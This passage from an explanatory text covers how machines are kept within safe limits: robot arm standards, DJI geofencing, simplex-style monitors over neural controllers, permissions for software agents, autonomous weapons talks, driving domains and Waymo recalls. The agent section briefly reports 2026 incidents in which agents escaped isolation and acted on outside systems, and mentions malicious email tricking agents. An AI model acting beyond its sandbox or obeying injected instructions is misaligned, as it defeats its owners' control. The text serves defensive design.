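This method guarantees that the arm stops before a person can touch it, provided that the sensors detect everyone and nobody runs. Someone running at 3 metres per second covers 1.2 metres in the 0.4 seconds the slower arm needs to react and stop, which uses up the whole separation distance even before the arm's own movement is added. Worn brakes are a less obvious danger because they lengthen the stopping time while everything appears to work normally.

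The other way of sharing a space is to allow contact but limit how hard the arm can push or strike. ISO/TS 15066 set different limits on force and pressure for different parts of the body. Lowering the speed helps a great deal, because the energy of a moving arm rises with the square of its speed. Ten kilograms moving at 1 metre per second carry 5 joules, and at a quarter of that speed about 0.3. This method works even if no sensor detects the person, but it depends on the designer correctly identifying what will touch whom. A push that is harmless from a padded elbow joint can puncture skin if it comes through the tip of a screwdriver, and a hand trapped against a table can't move away.

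An arm that is safe on its own can be unsafe with its tool and table, which is Robbins's point about judging the whole machine. ISO's *Robotics* (2025), the official summary of the manufacturers' part of the standard, so treats the robot as "an incomplete machine". The standard excludes military, medical and airborne robots, consumer products, and service robots in places open to the public, so it applies to an arm that packs boxes in a factory but not to the same arm serving coffee in a railway station.

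### Lines on a map

Physical fences cannot keep drones out of an airport's airspace, so drone makers set boundaries in software, a method called "geofencing." DJI, the Chinese company that leads the market in small drones, introduced geofencing on its drones in 2013. The drones compared their GPS position with a map of no-fly zones, warned the user when they were near one, and would not enter it (Fortune, 2015). After a DJI drone crashed in the White House compound in January 2015, the company announced an update to disable flights within 15.5 miles of downtown Washington and to geofence more than 10,000 airports (Kedmey, 2015). Operators of driverless vehicles set similar boundaries, along with limits on weather and speed.

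A geofence reliably stops a drone from crossing a line on a map only if the drone's position reading is correct and its map is current. If the GPS signal is wrong, or the airspace has been closed since the drone's last map update, the drone can fly straight in. The line also has to allow for braking, just as the robot's separation distance does. A drone that takes three seconds to stop from 15 metres per second travels about another 22 metres. A geofence can also keep out a drone that ought to be there, such as one searching for a missing person near an airfield.

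On 13 January 2025, DJI began replacing the hard limits in the United States with warnings. DJI (2025) said that its apps would display official data from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) and that its former no-fly zones would become "Enhanced Warning Zones". Pilots would get an alert, but The Droning Company's *DJI Removes No-Fly Zones* (2025) noted that they could bypass it.

DJI gave several reasons for the change. Aviation rules make the operator responsible for a flight. Formal drone rules were sparse in 2013, but national authorities now publish their own zones and enforce them. Drones also now use a system called Remote ID to broadcast the locations of both the drone and its operator, so the authorities can find offenders more easily. DJI had already made the change in several European countries during 2024. PetaPixel's *DJI Gets Rid of No-Fly Zones, Users Expected to Fly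 Safely* (2025) quotes a statement by DJI's policy head, Adam Welsh, that this had shown "no evidence of increased risk". The Verge's *DJI explains why it won’t stop drones from flying* drew two more reasons from an interview with the company: the change might make lifesaving flights easier, and it would save DJI some staffing costs.

Brendan Schulman, DJI's former head of policy, criticized the change. In posts reported in Engadget's *DJI will no longer block US users from flying drones* (2025), he said there was "substantial evidence" that automatic geofencing had contributed significantly to aviation safety, and he worried most about pilots who know little about airspace restrictions. Engadget also noted that pilots can switch off Remote ID on drones weighing less than 250 grams, which weakens the argument from Remote ID. Those drones would now have no geofence, and their pilots might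 be untraceable. Others suspected a political motive. Moore, in *DJI replaces geofences with advisories*, noted that the announcement came ten days after a US government notice that prepared the way for banning the company's drones, though DJI denied any connection.

Much of the coverage mentioned a collision a few days earlier, in which a small DJI drone damaged an aircraft fighting the Los Angeles wildfires. The collision is poor evidence against the change because the geofence was still in force at the time. Moore also notes that the aircraft's path seems to have stayed clear of the temporary restricted zones around the fires, so even an up-to-date geofence might not have stopped the drone.

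DJI was right that the law holds the pilot responsible, but that doesn't settle whether a drone should have a geofence. Remote ID helps the police find a pilot after a flight, whereas a geofence prevents the flight, and it works best on people who never meant to break a rule. DJI had a better argument about who should draw the map, since it is odd for a private manufacturer to decide where a rescue team may fly. But a manufacturer can enforce the official map instead of its own. The European experience would be more reassuring if somebody had published counts of near misses before and after the change.

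DJI has continued to move towards official data. Centrum.cz's *Zelená na mapě DJI neznamená povolený let* reported that since January 2026 the company has used the zones that European states issue for drones carrying a European class mark, and warned Czech pilots that a clear map in the app doesn't make a flight legal. The United States relies heavily on enforcement after the flight. *Drone seizures and arrests for flying too close to World Cup events* (Skores, 2026) reported that a 26-year-old Texan faced charges for allegedly flying too near a World Cup event while trying to film a church in Houston. If the allegation is true, he is the kind of pilot a geofence helps most.

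In May 2026 the FAA proposed a process through which the owners of power stations, refineries and other critical sites could apply for drone restrictions above them. Congress had wanted this by January 2017. Inman, LeBeau and Perry (2026) explain in *Citing National Security Needs, the FCC and FAA Take Steps* that the proposal gives site owners no authority to use geofencing, jamming or capture. It covers only fixed sites, so it wouldn't help a football tournament. Most commercial drones could still cross an ordinary restricted zone by the quickest practicable route if they broadcast Remote ID and notified the owner. The main limitation is that the restrictions would not physically impede a drone, as National Law Review's *FAA Proposes New Regulation to Enable Companies to Request Drone Flight Restrictions* (2026) points out. They would expose its pilot to heavy penalties, which will deter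 careful people but do much less to stop anyone who hasn't checked for restrictions.

### A simple monitor over a complex controller

Fences, speed caps and geofences apply the same limit whether or not the machine is about to do anything dangerous. A designer might prefer to restrict a complex controller, such as a neural network, only when it proposes an unsafe action. The designer could also check the controller's software thoroughly before switching it on, but there is a mathematical limit to what a general method of checking can establish.

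Englert, Siebert and Ziegler (2014), in *Logical Limitations to Machine Ethics*, illustrate this limit with a railway example. An engineer who may be a saboteur delivers software for setting the points, along with all of its source code. A robot must keep her in custody if the software could ever send a trolley into workers on a closed track, and release her otherwise. A right answer always exists, but no algorithm can find it for every program she might have written, even with the full source code and unlimited time.

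The proof builds on the halting problem, which Alan Turing made famous. Suppose a program *A* could always determine whether any given program would eventually stop on a given input. A programmer could then write another program, *B*, which takes a program's code and uses *A* to check whether that program stops when given its own code as input. *B* loops forever if *A* returns "yes" and stops if *A* returns "no". When *B* is given its own code, it therefore does the opposite of what *A* predicted. This contradicts the assumption that *A* is always right, so *A* cannot exist. Englert and colleagues extend this to whether a program will ever carry out a particular instruction, such as the one that sends the trolley the wrong way, and show that the problem remains even if the program always finishes quickly.

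This result rules out any method that works for all programs, but people can still prove that particular programs are safe, especially short ones written with the proof in mind. Engineers therefore try to keep the part that needs proving small, an approach they call run-time assurance. In one well-known form, the simplex architecture, a complex controller proposes each action and a simple monitor tests it against a rule. If the action fails the test, a simple backup controller takes over.

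Suppose a neural network drives a cart along a corridor that ends in a wall. Every tenth of a second it outputs a target speed, and the cart can brake at 2 metres per second squared. If the target is 2 metres per second, the cart will travel 0.2 metres before the next check and would then need 2²/(2 × 2) = 1 metre to stop. The monitor therefore allows this speed only if at least 1.2 metres of floor are free. Otherwise the backup controller brakes.

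The cart starts in a position from which it can stop in time, and the monitor permits a step only if the cart could still stop in time afterward. So the cart can always stop in time, however many steps it takes and whatever the network proposes. Nobody has to understand the network to be sure of this. This gives much stronger assurance than a good test record, because it also covers proposals that never came up in testing.

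However, the proof applies only to a cart with working brakes and an accurate distance sensor. On a wet floor where the cart can brake at only 1 metre per second squared, it needs 2.2 metres to stop, and a monitor still using the old figure will let it hit the wall. The monitor must run separately from the network so that a fault in one can't disable the other. There must also be a safe action to fall back on, which for a cart is stopping. An aeroplane can't stop in flight, so its backup controller must be able to fly it.

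The hardest problem is deciding what the monitor should look for. A simple sensor can detect a wall, but detecting the danger of a child about to run out from behind a parked van requires software that recognises children and predicts what they will do. Such software is usually another learned system, which nobody can prove correct. Winfield's danger-scoring robot has the same difficulty. A designer can avoid it by treating every moving object as a child, but the monitor will then intervene so often that the owner may switch it off. These monitors work best where a simple measurement, such as distance, height or temperature, is enough to detect the danger.

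### Permissions for software agents

The owner of a software agent that files expenses or edits code confines it through permissions, which limit the files it can read, the programs it can run, the sites it can contact and the money it can spend. These limits give a strong guarantee while they hold. If the agent's account can't make payments, no malicious email can trick the agent into making one. But the limits have to be enforced outside the agent. Telling an agent not to delete files may well work most of the time, but it can still delete them unless its account only allows it to read files.

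Good permissions also limit the damage when an agent goes wrong. If an agent can spend at most £50 a day and its access expires after seven days, it can lose its owner no more than £350. The owner can calculate this limit without predicting the agent's decisions.

Permissions that are safe separately are often unsafe together. An agent that can read customer records may be harmless, and so may one that can send email, but an agent that can do both can send the records to a stranger. Ten permissions make 45 pairs, and a reviewer who approves permissions one at a time checks none of those pairs. People also tend to widen permissions over time, because restrictions that keep interrupting an agent are annoying, and they rarely remove access that a finished task no longer needs. Some firms require human approval for riskier actions, which helps only if the person reviews each action properly.

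All of this assumes that the software enforcing the restrictions works. In several incidents in 2026, isolation failed and agents acted on systems outside the environments their developers had meant to keep them in. A firm should therefore plan for isolation to fail, and give an isolated agent only the accounts and credentials that the firm could tolerate it using outside.

### Limits on autonomous weapons

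Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026) defines autonomous weapons as those that select and attack targets based on sensor data rather than human input. This definition excludes software that only suggests targets to soldiers. Prompt Media's *ONU discută reglementarea armelor autonome bazate pe inteligență artificială* (2026) classifies Lavender and The Gospel, which the Israeli army has used in Gaza, as software that only suggests targets.

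The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) wants states to ban autonomous weapons whose effects nobody can adequately predict, and those that target people. For other autonomous weapons, it has since 2021 proposed limits that closely resemble the methods above. Under this proposal, a weapon would attack only certain types of target, such as objects that are military by nature, and would operate for a limited time, within a limited area, and only in situations where civilians are absent. The ICRC would also require a person to supervise the weapon and be able to switch it off.

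The limits on time and area depend on each other. A commander who launches a weapon knows roughly who is in the area at that moment. A car at 50 kilometres per hour crosses ten kilometres in 12 minutes, so a weapon that searches a ten-kilometre square for an hour may attack in surroundings the commander never assessed. Limiting the weapon to military objects such as radars doesn't remove the problem, because a family may have stopped beside one.

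Russia, the United States and Israel led the opposition to binding rules in 2026, according to ABC Color's *CICR lamenta falta de consenso para negociar acuerdo vinculante de armas autónomas* (2026). Governments resisting a treaty have mostly argued that humanitarian law already applies to every weapon, and that autonomous weapons may aim more accurately than frightened or tired soldiers. Both arguments have some force. Existing law requires commanders to distinguish civilians from combatants, but it doesn't specify how long a machine may search without a new decision, and the ICRC wants to fill that gap. The accuracy argument supports allowing some autonomous weapons, and the ICRC's proposal would allow some.

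Verification is a harder problem for the treaty's supporters. Inspectors can count missiles, but two drones that look identical may have different time limits in their software, and an update can remove a limit overnight. A government that follows the rules may reasonably fear that an enemy won't. A buyer can't fully rely on inspecting the code either. Englert and colleagues give the example of a defence ministry whose weapons contain many parts from a single foreign company, and that wants to recheck all the embedded software for sabotage. They prove that no general program can do this.

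The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a UN treaty with 128 member states, which decide by consensus. Prompt Media reported that the treaty's group of governmental experts agreed on a final report on 4 September 2026. The report contains elements for a possible instrument but doesn't settle its legal form. Campaigners wanted the November review conference in Geneva to turn the report into a one-year mandate to negotiate a binding protocol. The month before, 163 states had backed negotiations in a UN General Assembly committee.

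The conference ended early on 21 November with a compromise. *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (News, 2026) reported that the experts would have two years to develop an instrument and recommend its legal status. ABC Color described this as an agreement to open formal negotiations, but the ICRC (2026) regretted that states had "failed to agree to a clear and immediate negotiation mandate" for binding rules. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the outcome a significant achievement and said a binding treaty was still possible. At the end of 2026 there was no treaty specifically on autonomous weapons, and any member state could still block one under the consensus rule when the experts report back.

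## Setting the conditions in which a vehicle may drive itself

A driverless car needs several limits at once, because a car that can handle a street on a dry afternoon may not be able to handle it in fog or when police have set up a roadblock. Its maker combines these limits in an operational design domain (ODD), a statement of the roads, speeds, weather and other conditions in which it designed the car to drive itself.

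The term comes from J3016, in which the engineering society SAE sorts driving automation into levels. In a Level 2 car, the software steers and controls the speed while the driver watches the road. At Level 3, the software does all the driving within its domain, but a person must take over when the car signals. At Level 4, nobody has to take over. If the car can't continue, it must reach a minimal risk condition by itself, which is a stable state, usually a stop, in which a crash is less likely. A Level 5 car would work everywhere, so it would have no limits to describe. ISO 34503 (*Road Vehicles*, 2023), the standard for describing these domains, therefore applies mainly to Levels 3 and 4.

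ISO sorts the conditions into three groups. Scenery covers everything fixed in place, such as road types, lanes, junctions, signs and surfaces. A drawbridge counts as scenery because it stays in place, even though it opens and closes. Environmental conditions cover weather, dust, smoke, light and the car's data connection. Dynamic elements are the other road users and the car itself. A mud-covered sensor fits none of these groups well, so an annex to the standard gives a broader description that includes the vehicle's internal state. *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* (2026) describes a similar extension for ships, an "operational envelope" that includes what the human operators and the fallback systems can do.

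The place where a car will drive usually has conditions outside the car's domain. A town may get snow, for example, even if the domain excludes it. ISO concedes that in practice no domain definition will cover everything that happens in a real place, so the car also needs a way to get out of conditions it wasn't designed for.

### How makers write the conditions

A tester or a computer has to be able to check each condition. *Formalization of Operational Domain and Operational Design Domain for Automated Vehicles* (2024) builds a domain from statements that compare an attribute with a value, such as "road type = motorway" or "speed < 60 km/h". Each statement is either true or false at any place and time. "Good weather" is not such a statement because it contains no value to compare.

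*Formalizing Operational Design Domains with the Pkl Language* (Skoglund, Warg and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes restrictive definitions, which allow only the conditions the maker lists, from permissive ones, which allow every condition the maker doesn't exclude. If the maker overlooks a condition such as hail, a restrictive definition rules out driving in it, while a permissive one allows it. The restrictive form is therefore safer, but only if the car can tell that it's hailing.

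Broad terms can undo this advantage. Under ISO's rules, a maker who lists a general attribute also accepts every condition that falls under it. "Rain" therefore includes a cloudburst, and a zone includes everything inside it that the maker hasn't excluded. If a car can handle only light rain, below 2.5 millimetres an hour, the maker has to state that limit in the domain.

Conditions can also depend on one another. ISO gives the example of a car with a top speed of 70 km/h in dry weather and 40 km/h in rain. Skoglund and colleagues write such rules into a template that software can check. The template has no default for which side of the road traffic drives on, so an engineer must choose left or right to complete the file.

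### A specification for a small robotaxi service

Suppose a firm runs ten Level 4 robotaxis in the centre of a small town. The longest trip is four kilometres and takes about 12 minutes. The firm writes a restrictive domain, starting with how far away the cars must be able to detect a pedestrian.

At 50 km/h a car covers 13.9 metres a second. If it needs half a second to react and brakes at 4 metres per second squared on a wet road, it travels 7 metres before braking and 24 metres while braking, or 31 metres in all. At 30 km/h the total is 13 metres. The firm doubles these distances, because tyres wear and pedestrians move, and rounds them up to 65 and 30 metres. It replaces the condition "no thick fog" with these distances as the minimum visibility at each speed, which the car can check.

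The car can use its lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses, to check how far it can detect objects. A visibility report from the nearest airport wouldn't be suitable, because it describes what people can see at the airport. The map holds the position of every signpost, so if the lidar gets no return from a post 65 metres away, the lidar's range has probably fallen. A signpost reflects light better than a dark coat does, so the firm first has to compare how well the lidar detects each, using a dummy in a dark coat.

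The same calculation rules out driving on ice. A car that can brake at only 1 metre per second squared needs 39 metres to stop from 30 km/h, which is more than the 30 metres it has to see at that speed.

The instrument matters as much as the limit. Many rain gauges count in steps of 0.2 millimetres. At 2.5 millimetres an hour, one step takes almost five minutes, long enough for a car at 50 km/h to drive the whole four kilometres. The firm therefore fits an optical sensor to each windscreen and uses weather radar to track approaching rain. It stops accepting trips 20 minutes before heavy rain is due, which leaves time for the longest trip and for parking.

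| Condition | Limit | What checks it | What happens near the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roads | Listed streets with speed limits up to 50 km/h; no level crossings | Map, satellite position and lidar | Route planner offers no route across the boundary |
| Rain | Under 2.5 mm/h at up to 50 km/h; 2.5–7.6 mm/h at up to 30 km/h; nothing heavier | Windscreen sensor; weather radar | No new trips if heavier rain is 20 minutes away; cars caught in it slow down and park |
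| Detection range | 65 m at 50 km/h; 30 m at 30 km/h | Lidar returns from mapped signposts | Car slows as the range falls, and parks before it reaches 30 m |
| Ice | Road surface above 3°C | Roadside temperature sensors | No new trips below 5°C; all cars parked before 3°C |
| Standing water | No deeper than 5 cm | Depth gauges in two underpasses; car's cameras and lidar | Map closes an underpass at 2 cm; a car that meets water of unknown depth stops short and turns back |
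| Wind | Gusts under 60 km/h | Wind gauge at the depot; forecast feed | No new trips above 50 km/h |
| Light | Daylight or working street lamps | Sunset times; town's lamp-fault feed; cameras | Planner avoids dark streets; a car that meets one slows to 30 km/h and leaves by the next lit street |
| Other road users | Ordinary traffic, cyclists, pedestrians and emergency vehicles; no processions | Town's events calendar; cameras | Map closes the street beforehand; a car that meets a procession waits before the junction and alerts staff |
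| Roadworks | No closed lanes | Town's permit feed; cameras for cones and signs | Planner avoids them; a car that detects cones stays out and alerts staff |
| Data link | No gap longer than 10 seconds | Test signal every second | Car parks in the next suitable place, using its stored map |

When rainfall is close to a limit, a car could keep switching between two speeds. The firm prevents this by letting cars return to 50 km/h only after ten minutes of lighter rain. ISO also allows limits with a duration, such as no more than two minutes of heavy rain, so that a car would not have to stop for every brief shower.

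Some rows are much easier to enforce than others. Temperature falls slowly, so a dispatcher has time to bring the cars in. A procession that isn't in the calendar can come round a corner in seconds, and cars can still meet fire engines even if the firm leaves them out of the domain. ISO wants makers to test a car inside its domain, across the boundary and outside it, including whether it will start outside the domain. The firm could run some of these tests by feeding false sensor readings to a parked car. It would have to test for cones and hand signals on a closed road, because the difficulty is recognising them.

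### Leaving the domain

A car leaves its domain safely if it detects the limit in advance. ISO requires enough warning for the car to make one of three responses. It can continue in a more limited way, for instance at a lower speed; prompt a person to take over, if someone is supposed to be ready; or carry out a minimal risk manoeuvre, which brings it to its minimal risk condition.

Handover takes time because the driver may have been reading. Under UN Regulation 157, which covers automated lane keeping, the car normally gives the driver at least ten seconds to take over before it begins to stop by itself. At 130 km/h it travels about 360 metres in that time. A robotaxi with an empty driver's seat has nobody to hand over to, so safety depends on where it stops.

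Stopping can be the more dangerous choice. On a motorway, a driver who approaches at 110 km/h, takes 1.5 seconds to react and brakes at 6 metres per second squared needs about 124 metres to stop. If a robotaxi has stopped in the lane 100 metres beyond a blind bend, that driver will hit it. The robotaxi would have done better to continue slowly to the hard shoulder, even if this meant driving a little further in weather outside its domain. The firm's limits therefore need enough margin that the car can still manage for a few minutes in conditions just beyond them.

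A car that has stopped safely can still obstruct other vehicles. During the San Francisco power cut of December 2025, stalled Waymo cars held up one emergency vehicle for 40 minutes, according to Head Topics' *NHTSA Questions Waymo School Bus Fix*. The firm should rank its stopping places, with a parking bay first and a traffic lane last, and its cars should be able to pull aside for a fire engine even after stopping.

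### Why cars get into conditions they can't handle

A domain can fail because it omits a relevant condition, because the car doesn't detect a listed condition, or because the car detects the condition and responds badly. Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, had failures of the last two kinds, and probably of the first, between late 2025 and late 2026. Much of the evidence comes from recall reports that Waymo wrote and filed with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator.

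Omissions are the hardest to prove from outside, because these reports don't set out Waymo's whole domain. The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* reported that one recall in November 2026 followed a collision in which a car had obeyed a police officer's directions and something then briefly blocked the officer from view. Waymo's engineers had evidently planned for hand signals, but perhaps not for the car losing sight of the officer giving them. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, describes another likely omission. A Waymo car drove briefly onto the shoulder to overtake police who were slowing the traffic with a rolling roadblock. Such a roadblock moves with the traffic, so a map of planned roadworks can't include it.

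Roadworks gave a clearer example of failed detection. In April 2026, Waymo cars in Phoenix drove past ramp closure signs into planned freeway construction zones six times, five of them on one day. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) attributes this to the cars not recognising the signs. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved the cars' response to closures. Then, on 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones into lanes with active construction. The report says the software may have failed to recognise the construction zone or may have given more weight to avoiding other freeway hazards. Better cameras might fix the first problem but not the second.

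Waymo restricted freeway driving again, began installing new software on 16 June and started returning to freeways on 25 June. The new software improved recognition of construction zones, gave them more weight relative to other hazards, and slowed the car when it might be in one. But Rivers reports eight more incidents in closed lanes between 1 October and 6 November, and three more on 9 November. California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo from the state's freeways, and the company then stopped driving on freeways nationwide and recalled all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles.

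Waymo said that these closed-lane incidents caused no injuries or collisions. Engadget's *Waymo recalls robotaxis after they drove into closed freeway lanes* quotes a spokesperson who called the recalls "standard steps in our rigorous safety approach". The lack of collisions is some evidence that the cars can avoid obstacles, but there were too few incidents to tell us much about the risk to a road worker who steps out from behind a lorry. Taking freeways off the map is also the only remedy here that outsiders can easily check, since anyone who sees a driverless Waymo on a freeway knows that the remedy has failed.

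On 20 April 2026 an empty Waymo car reached an impassable flooded stretch of a road with a 40 mph limit. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the car detected water that might be too deep, slowed down, and drove on. Slowing down is a reasonable response to a puddle, but a car that can't measure the depth of water shouldn't enter it at any speed. Waymo narrowed the domain the same day, using weather controls and map changes to keep cars away from faster roads that might flood. This interim measure didn't correct the decision to drive on, and NHTSA reminded the company that it still had to describe a final remedy.

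The school-bus case shows how one sensible rule can override another. American drivers must generally stop for a school bus that has its red lights flashing and its stop arm out, because children may be getting on or off. Waymo had also designed its cars to avoid holding up buses and priority vehicles such as fire engines. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) explains that the two features worked together until an August 2025 software release changed how the cars predicted other road users' behavior. Some cars then stopped for a bus, wrongly calculated that they were in its way, and drove off while its stop arm was still out.

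Only the software had changed, not the roads, the weather or the buses, so a maker needs to test the whole domain again after an update, including the parts that the update wasn't meant to affect. Waymo corrected the software in all its affected cars between 5 and 17 November 2025 and recalled 3,067 vehicles in December. It knew of 12 police citations linked to the fault and no collisions.

It is still disputed whether the correction worked. The Austin school district counted 19 violations and, according to a letter in NHTSA's file, five of them came after Waymo gave an assurance on 5 November that updates were in place. Waymo didn't finish installing the correction until 17 November, so some of the cars involved may not have had it yet. Late installation can't explain all the violations, though. The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* reported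 that NHTSA opened a query in November 2026 because most of the incidents had happened after the installation was complete. Waymo replied that it had improved the cars significantly and had received no citations since March. This is encouraging, but the period since March includes the summer holidays, when few school buses run, and police don't see every violation.

Correcting the software's bus rule would not have prevented at least one later incident, which had a different cause. In January 2026 a Waymo car in Austin stopped for a school bus, then drove on after a remote worker wrongly answered that the bus's signals weren't active, according to *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB).

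### Domains that the driver has to enforce

A Waymo car has to keep itself within the conditions it is designed for. In many cars with driver assistance, the manual describes where the system works, and the driver decides whether to follow it. In *Ethics and Self-driving Cars*, Santoni de Sio (2016) foresaw an automated mode that might work only on well-maintained, well-mapped and well-marked motorways. In May 2016, a driver in Williston, Florida, died when his Tesla, with its Level 2 system Autopilot on, hit a lorry crossing the road.

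The NTSB found that Tesla had intended Autopilot's steering for limited-access roads, where lorries don't cross, but let drivers switch it on elsewhere. It recommended that Tesla and several other makers restrict such systems to the conditions they had designed them for. According to a later NTSB report, Tesla replied that such limits don't apply to a Level 2 system because the driver decides which conditions are suitable. In 2019 another Tesla driver died in a very similar crash in Delray Beach, Florida.

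Tesla's argument has some merit. A driver can see that an unlisted country road is empty and straight, and a maker that blocks the system there removes help from someone who will drive the road anyway. But the driver can judge whether the system is safe there only if he knows what the software fails to detect, and he has little reason to suspect such failures after it has worked for months on roads it wasn't designed for.

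NHTSA reached a similar view after examining hundreds of crashes. When it closed its main Autopilot investigation in April 2024, it concluded that Tesla had let drivers use the system very widely while checking their attention only weakly. Tesla had recalled about two million cars in December 2023, although it disagreed with the agency's analysis. The recall update added warnings and extra checks on drivers who used the steering feature away from motorways. NHTSA then opened a query into whether this was enough, partly because crashes had continued and drivers could reverse some of the changes.

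General Motors is stricter with Super Cruise, also a Level 2 system, which works only on roads the company has mapped. The same limit would have prevented Autopilot's use on the road at Williston, unless somebody had wrongly added that road to the map. But a driver can still use Super Cruise in thick fog on a mapped motorway if the sensors work well enough to keep it on. A machine can enforce limits on where it operates far more dependably than it can recognise a sudden danger, as Waymo's trouble with cones also shows. Makers of Level 2 systems could therefore have the car enforce the limits on roads and speed, and let the driver judge only the conditions it can't measure.

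### What makers have to declare

The rules differ mostly in whether an authority examines the domain before the car goes on the road. UN Regulation 157 requires a road that excludes pedestrians and cyclists and has a physical barrier between opposing traffic, and since 2023 it has allowed speeds of up to 130 km/h. Within these limits, the maker declares the conditions for which it designed the system and shows the approval authority how the system responds when those conditions end. The regulation covers only lane keeping and, since 2023, automated lane changes. UN members have been preparing a broader regulation for automated driving.

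The European Union's Regulation 2022/1426 requires makers of fully automated vehicles, such as robotaxis and shuttles, to describe the domain and its boundaries, and to explain how the vehicle recognises them and reaches a minimal risk condition. The approval authority assesses this description and has the vehicle tested against it. In China's pilot programme, which began in November 2023, makers define "design operating conditions". Like the extended description in ISO's annex, these can cover the state of the vehicle and its occupants as well as the road.

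The United States has no federal approval of this kind. Makers certify that their own vehicles meet the federal safety standards, none of which requires them to declare a domain. Federal guidance has encouraged them since 2016 to document one. States can require more. California's 2018 rules for driverless services required an applicant to identify the domain, name any common conditions, such as snow or fog, in which the cars couldn't drive reliably, and certify that the cars couldn't drive themselves outside the domain.

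Declaring the conditions in which a car may drive itself doesn't enable it to recognise a row of cones, but a state that issues permits by domain can quickly withdraw part of a permit. California's freeway ban took effect within about a week of the incidents of 9 November 2026. NHTSA opened its query into a school-bus correction by Waymo on the day of those incidents, a year after Waymo had finished installing the correction.

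## Changing the surroundings to suit the machine

Waymo's cars drove past ramp closure signs in Phoenix because they didn't recognise the signs. The company can improve its software, but a road authority could also fit the signs with transmitters. A car that receives a radio message saying the ramp is closed doesn't need to recognise the sign, although it still has to give the message enough weight when deciding where to drive.

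Changing the surroundings can keep something away from the machine, as a fence keeps a child away from a robot arm, or make something easier to detect, as the transmitter would. In Ashby's terms, the fence removes some of the situations the machine would otherwise face, and the transmitter gives it better information about those that remain.

Floridi (2019), in *What the Near Future of Artificial Intelligence Could Be*, explained why this helps by distinguishing a task's complexity from its difficulty. Complexity is how many steps and how much memory a computer needs for the task. Difficulty is how much skill it takes, especially with the hands. Chess is complex but easy, since anyone can move the pieces, while tying a shoelace is simple but difficult. Machines handle complexity much better than difficulty, so Floridi expected successful machines to come from turning difficult tasks into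 complex ones. In 2016, for example, Nike launched a shoe that tightens itself with a sensor, a motor and cables, so no robot was needed to tie the laces. TEO, an 80-kilogram humanoid from Madrid, could iron a shirt once somebody had put the shirt on the board, but Floridi expected the future of ironing to be box-like machines instead.

His scale of difficulty is loose, and a task that was difficult for robots in 2019 may not stay difficult. He allowed for this by describing enveloping as a trade-off with the machine's abilities. *Autonomous Mobile Robots on a Computing Field* (2026) explores one extreme of that trade-off, where the robots are as weak as possible and the floor makes up for it. Its mathematical model treats the floor as a grid of cells that change state according to their neighbours. Each robot senses only the cells next to it, but signals cross the floor at one cell per step,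 so the robot can respond to things far away. The aim is to find the fewest states the cells need.

### Warehouse, metro, mine and road

Amazon bought the robot maker Kiva Systems for $775 million in 2012 and laid out warehouses around its machines. Flat robots drive under shelving units, lift them and carry them to workers at the edge of a fenced floor. Each robot finds its position from markers on the floor. The robots don't meet forklifts, and they don't have to pick goods off the shelves because the workers do that. Staff who go in to clear a fault wear a vest whose signal makes nearby robots slow down.

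A firm can also alter a building without keeping people out. *Infrastructure-based Autonomous Mobile Robots for Internal Logistics* (2025) describes a Volvo truck factory where six robots work in regular production, carrying mufflers 150 metres to the assembly line up to 130 times a day among pedestrians and manually driven vehicles. To make the robots cheaper, the engineers removed their expensive sensors and computers and put cameras on the ceiling. A local computer cluster uses the images to locate the robots and anything in their way, then sends each robot a path over Wi-Fi. Each robot follows its path by measuring how far its motors have turned. Six robots on one route are too few for us to learn much about safety.

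The operator of the Paris metro converted Line 1 to driverless trains between 2007 and 2012 while the line kept carrying passengers. The tunnels already kept out other traffic. Doors along the platform edge now keep people off the track and open only when a train has stopped in line with them. Vancouver and Nuremberg run driverless trains without platform doors, using sensors that stop the train when someone gets onto the track. Sensors are cheaper to fit to an old station, but they don't prevent falls.

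In 2018 the mining company Rio Tinto began running driverless iron-ore trains, each about 2.4 kilometres long, in the Pilbara region of Western Australia. The system cost about US$940 million. People stayed off the line mainly because few live near it. The company upgraded the level crossings on public roads and fitted cameras there. Driverless lorries haul ore in some of the region's pits. Other vehicles in those pits carry transmitters that report their position, and anyone without one has to stay out.

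A road is much harder to close off. Robbins imagined a fully enveloped road network, with signalling signs and no pedestrians, cyclists or human drivers. He worried that the money would go to this network while people who couldn't afford a driverless car were left with a crumbling one. He also imagined machines that rely on sensors implanted in people and so could not detect anyone who refused an implant. Robbins supports envelopment, but he accepts that an envelope can be unethical.

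Using reserved lanes is a milder way to change the machine's surroundings. Taipei plans to run driverless buses in 15 of its bus lanes from the second half of 2027, according to UDN's *審計部示警…地方拚自駕 中央成斷點*, a Taiwanese news report on a government audit. The lanes would keep the buses away from most car traffic, but they would still meet junctions and people crossing the road.

| Place | What the machine no longer has to handle | Who stays out | Cost |
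|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon's robot floor | Forklifts, people on foot, uncertainty about its own position | Everyone except staff clearing faults | $775 million for the robot maker, plus buildings laid out for robots |
| Paris Line 1 | People and large objects on the track | Passengers, until a train has stopped | Five years of work, platform doors at every station and new trains |
| Pilbara railway | Nearly all other traffic, except at crossings | The public, who wait at crossings | About US$940 million |
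| Taipei's bus lanes (planned) | Most cars | Other drivers | Road space that cars could have used |
| Robbins's road (imagined) | Unexpected road users and unreadable signs | Pedestrians, cyclists and human drivers | A rebuilt road, partly at the expense of people who can't use it |

In the warehouse, the metro and the mine, one organisation controls both the place and the machines, so it pays for the alterations and also collects the savings. The machines also never leave. Amazon's early robots didn't need to recognise cyclists because there would be none on the warehouse floor, but a car needs that ability if even one street on its route is unaltered. Altering only some roads therefore does little to simplify a car unless it stays on those roads, as Robbins's would have to.

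### Have robotaxis proved Floridi wrong?

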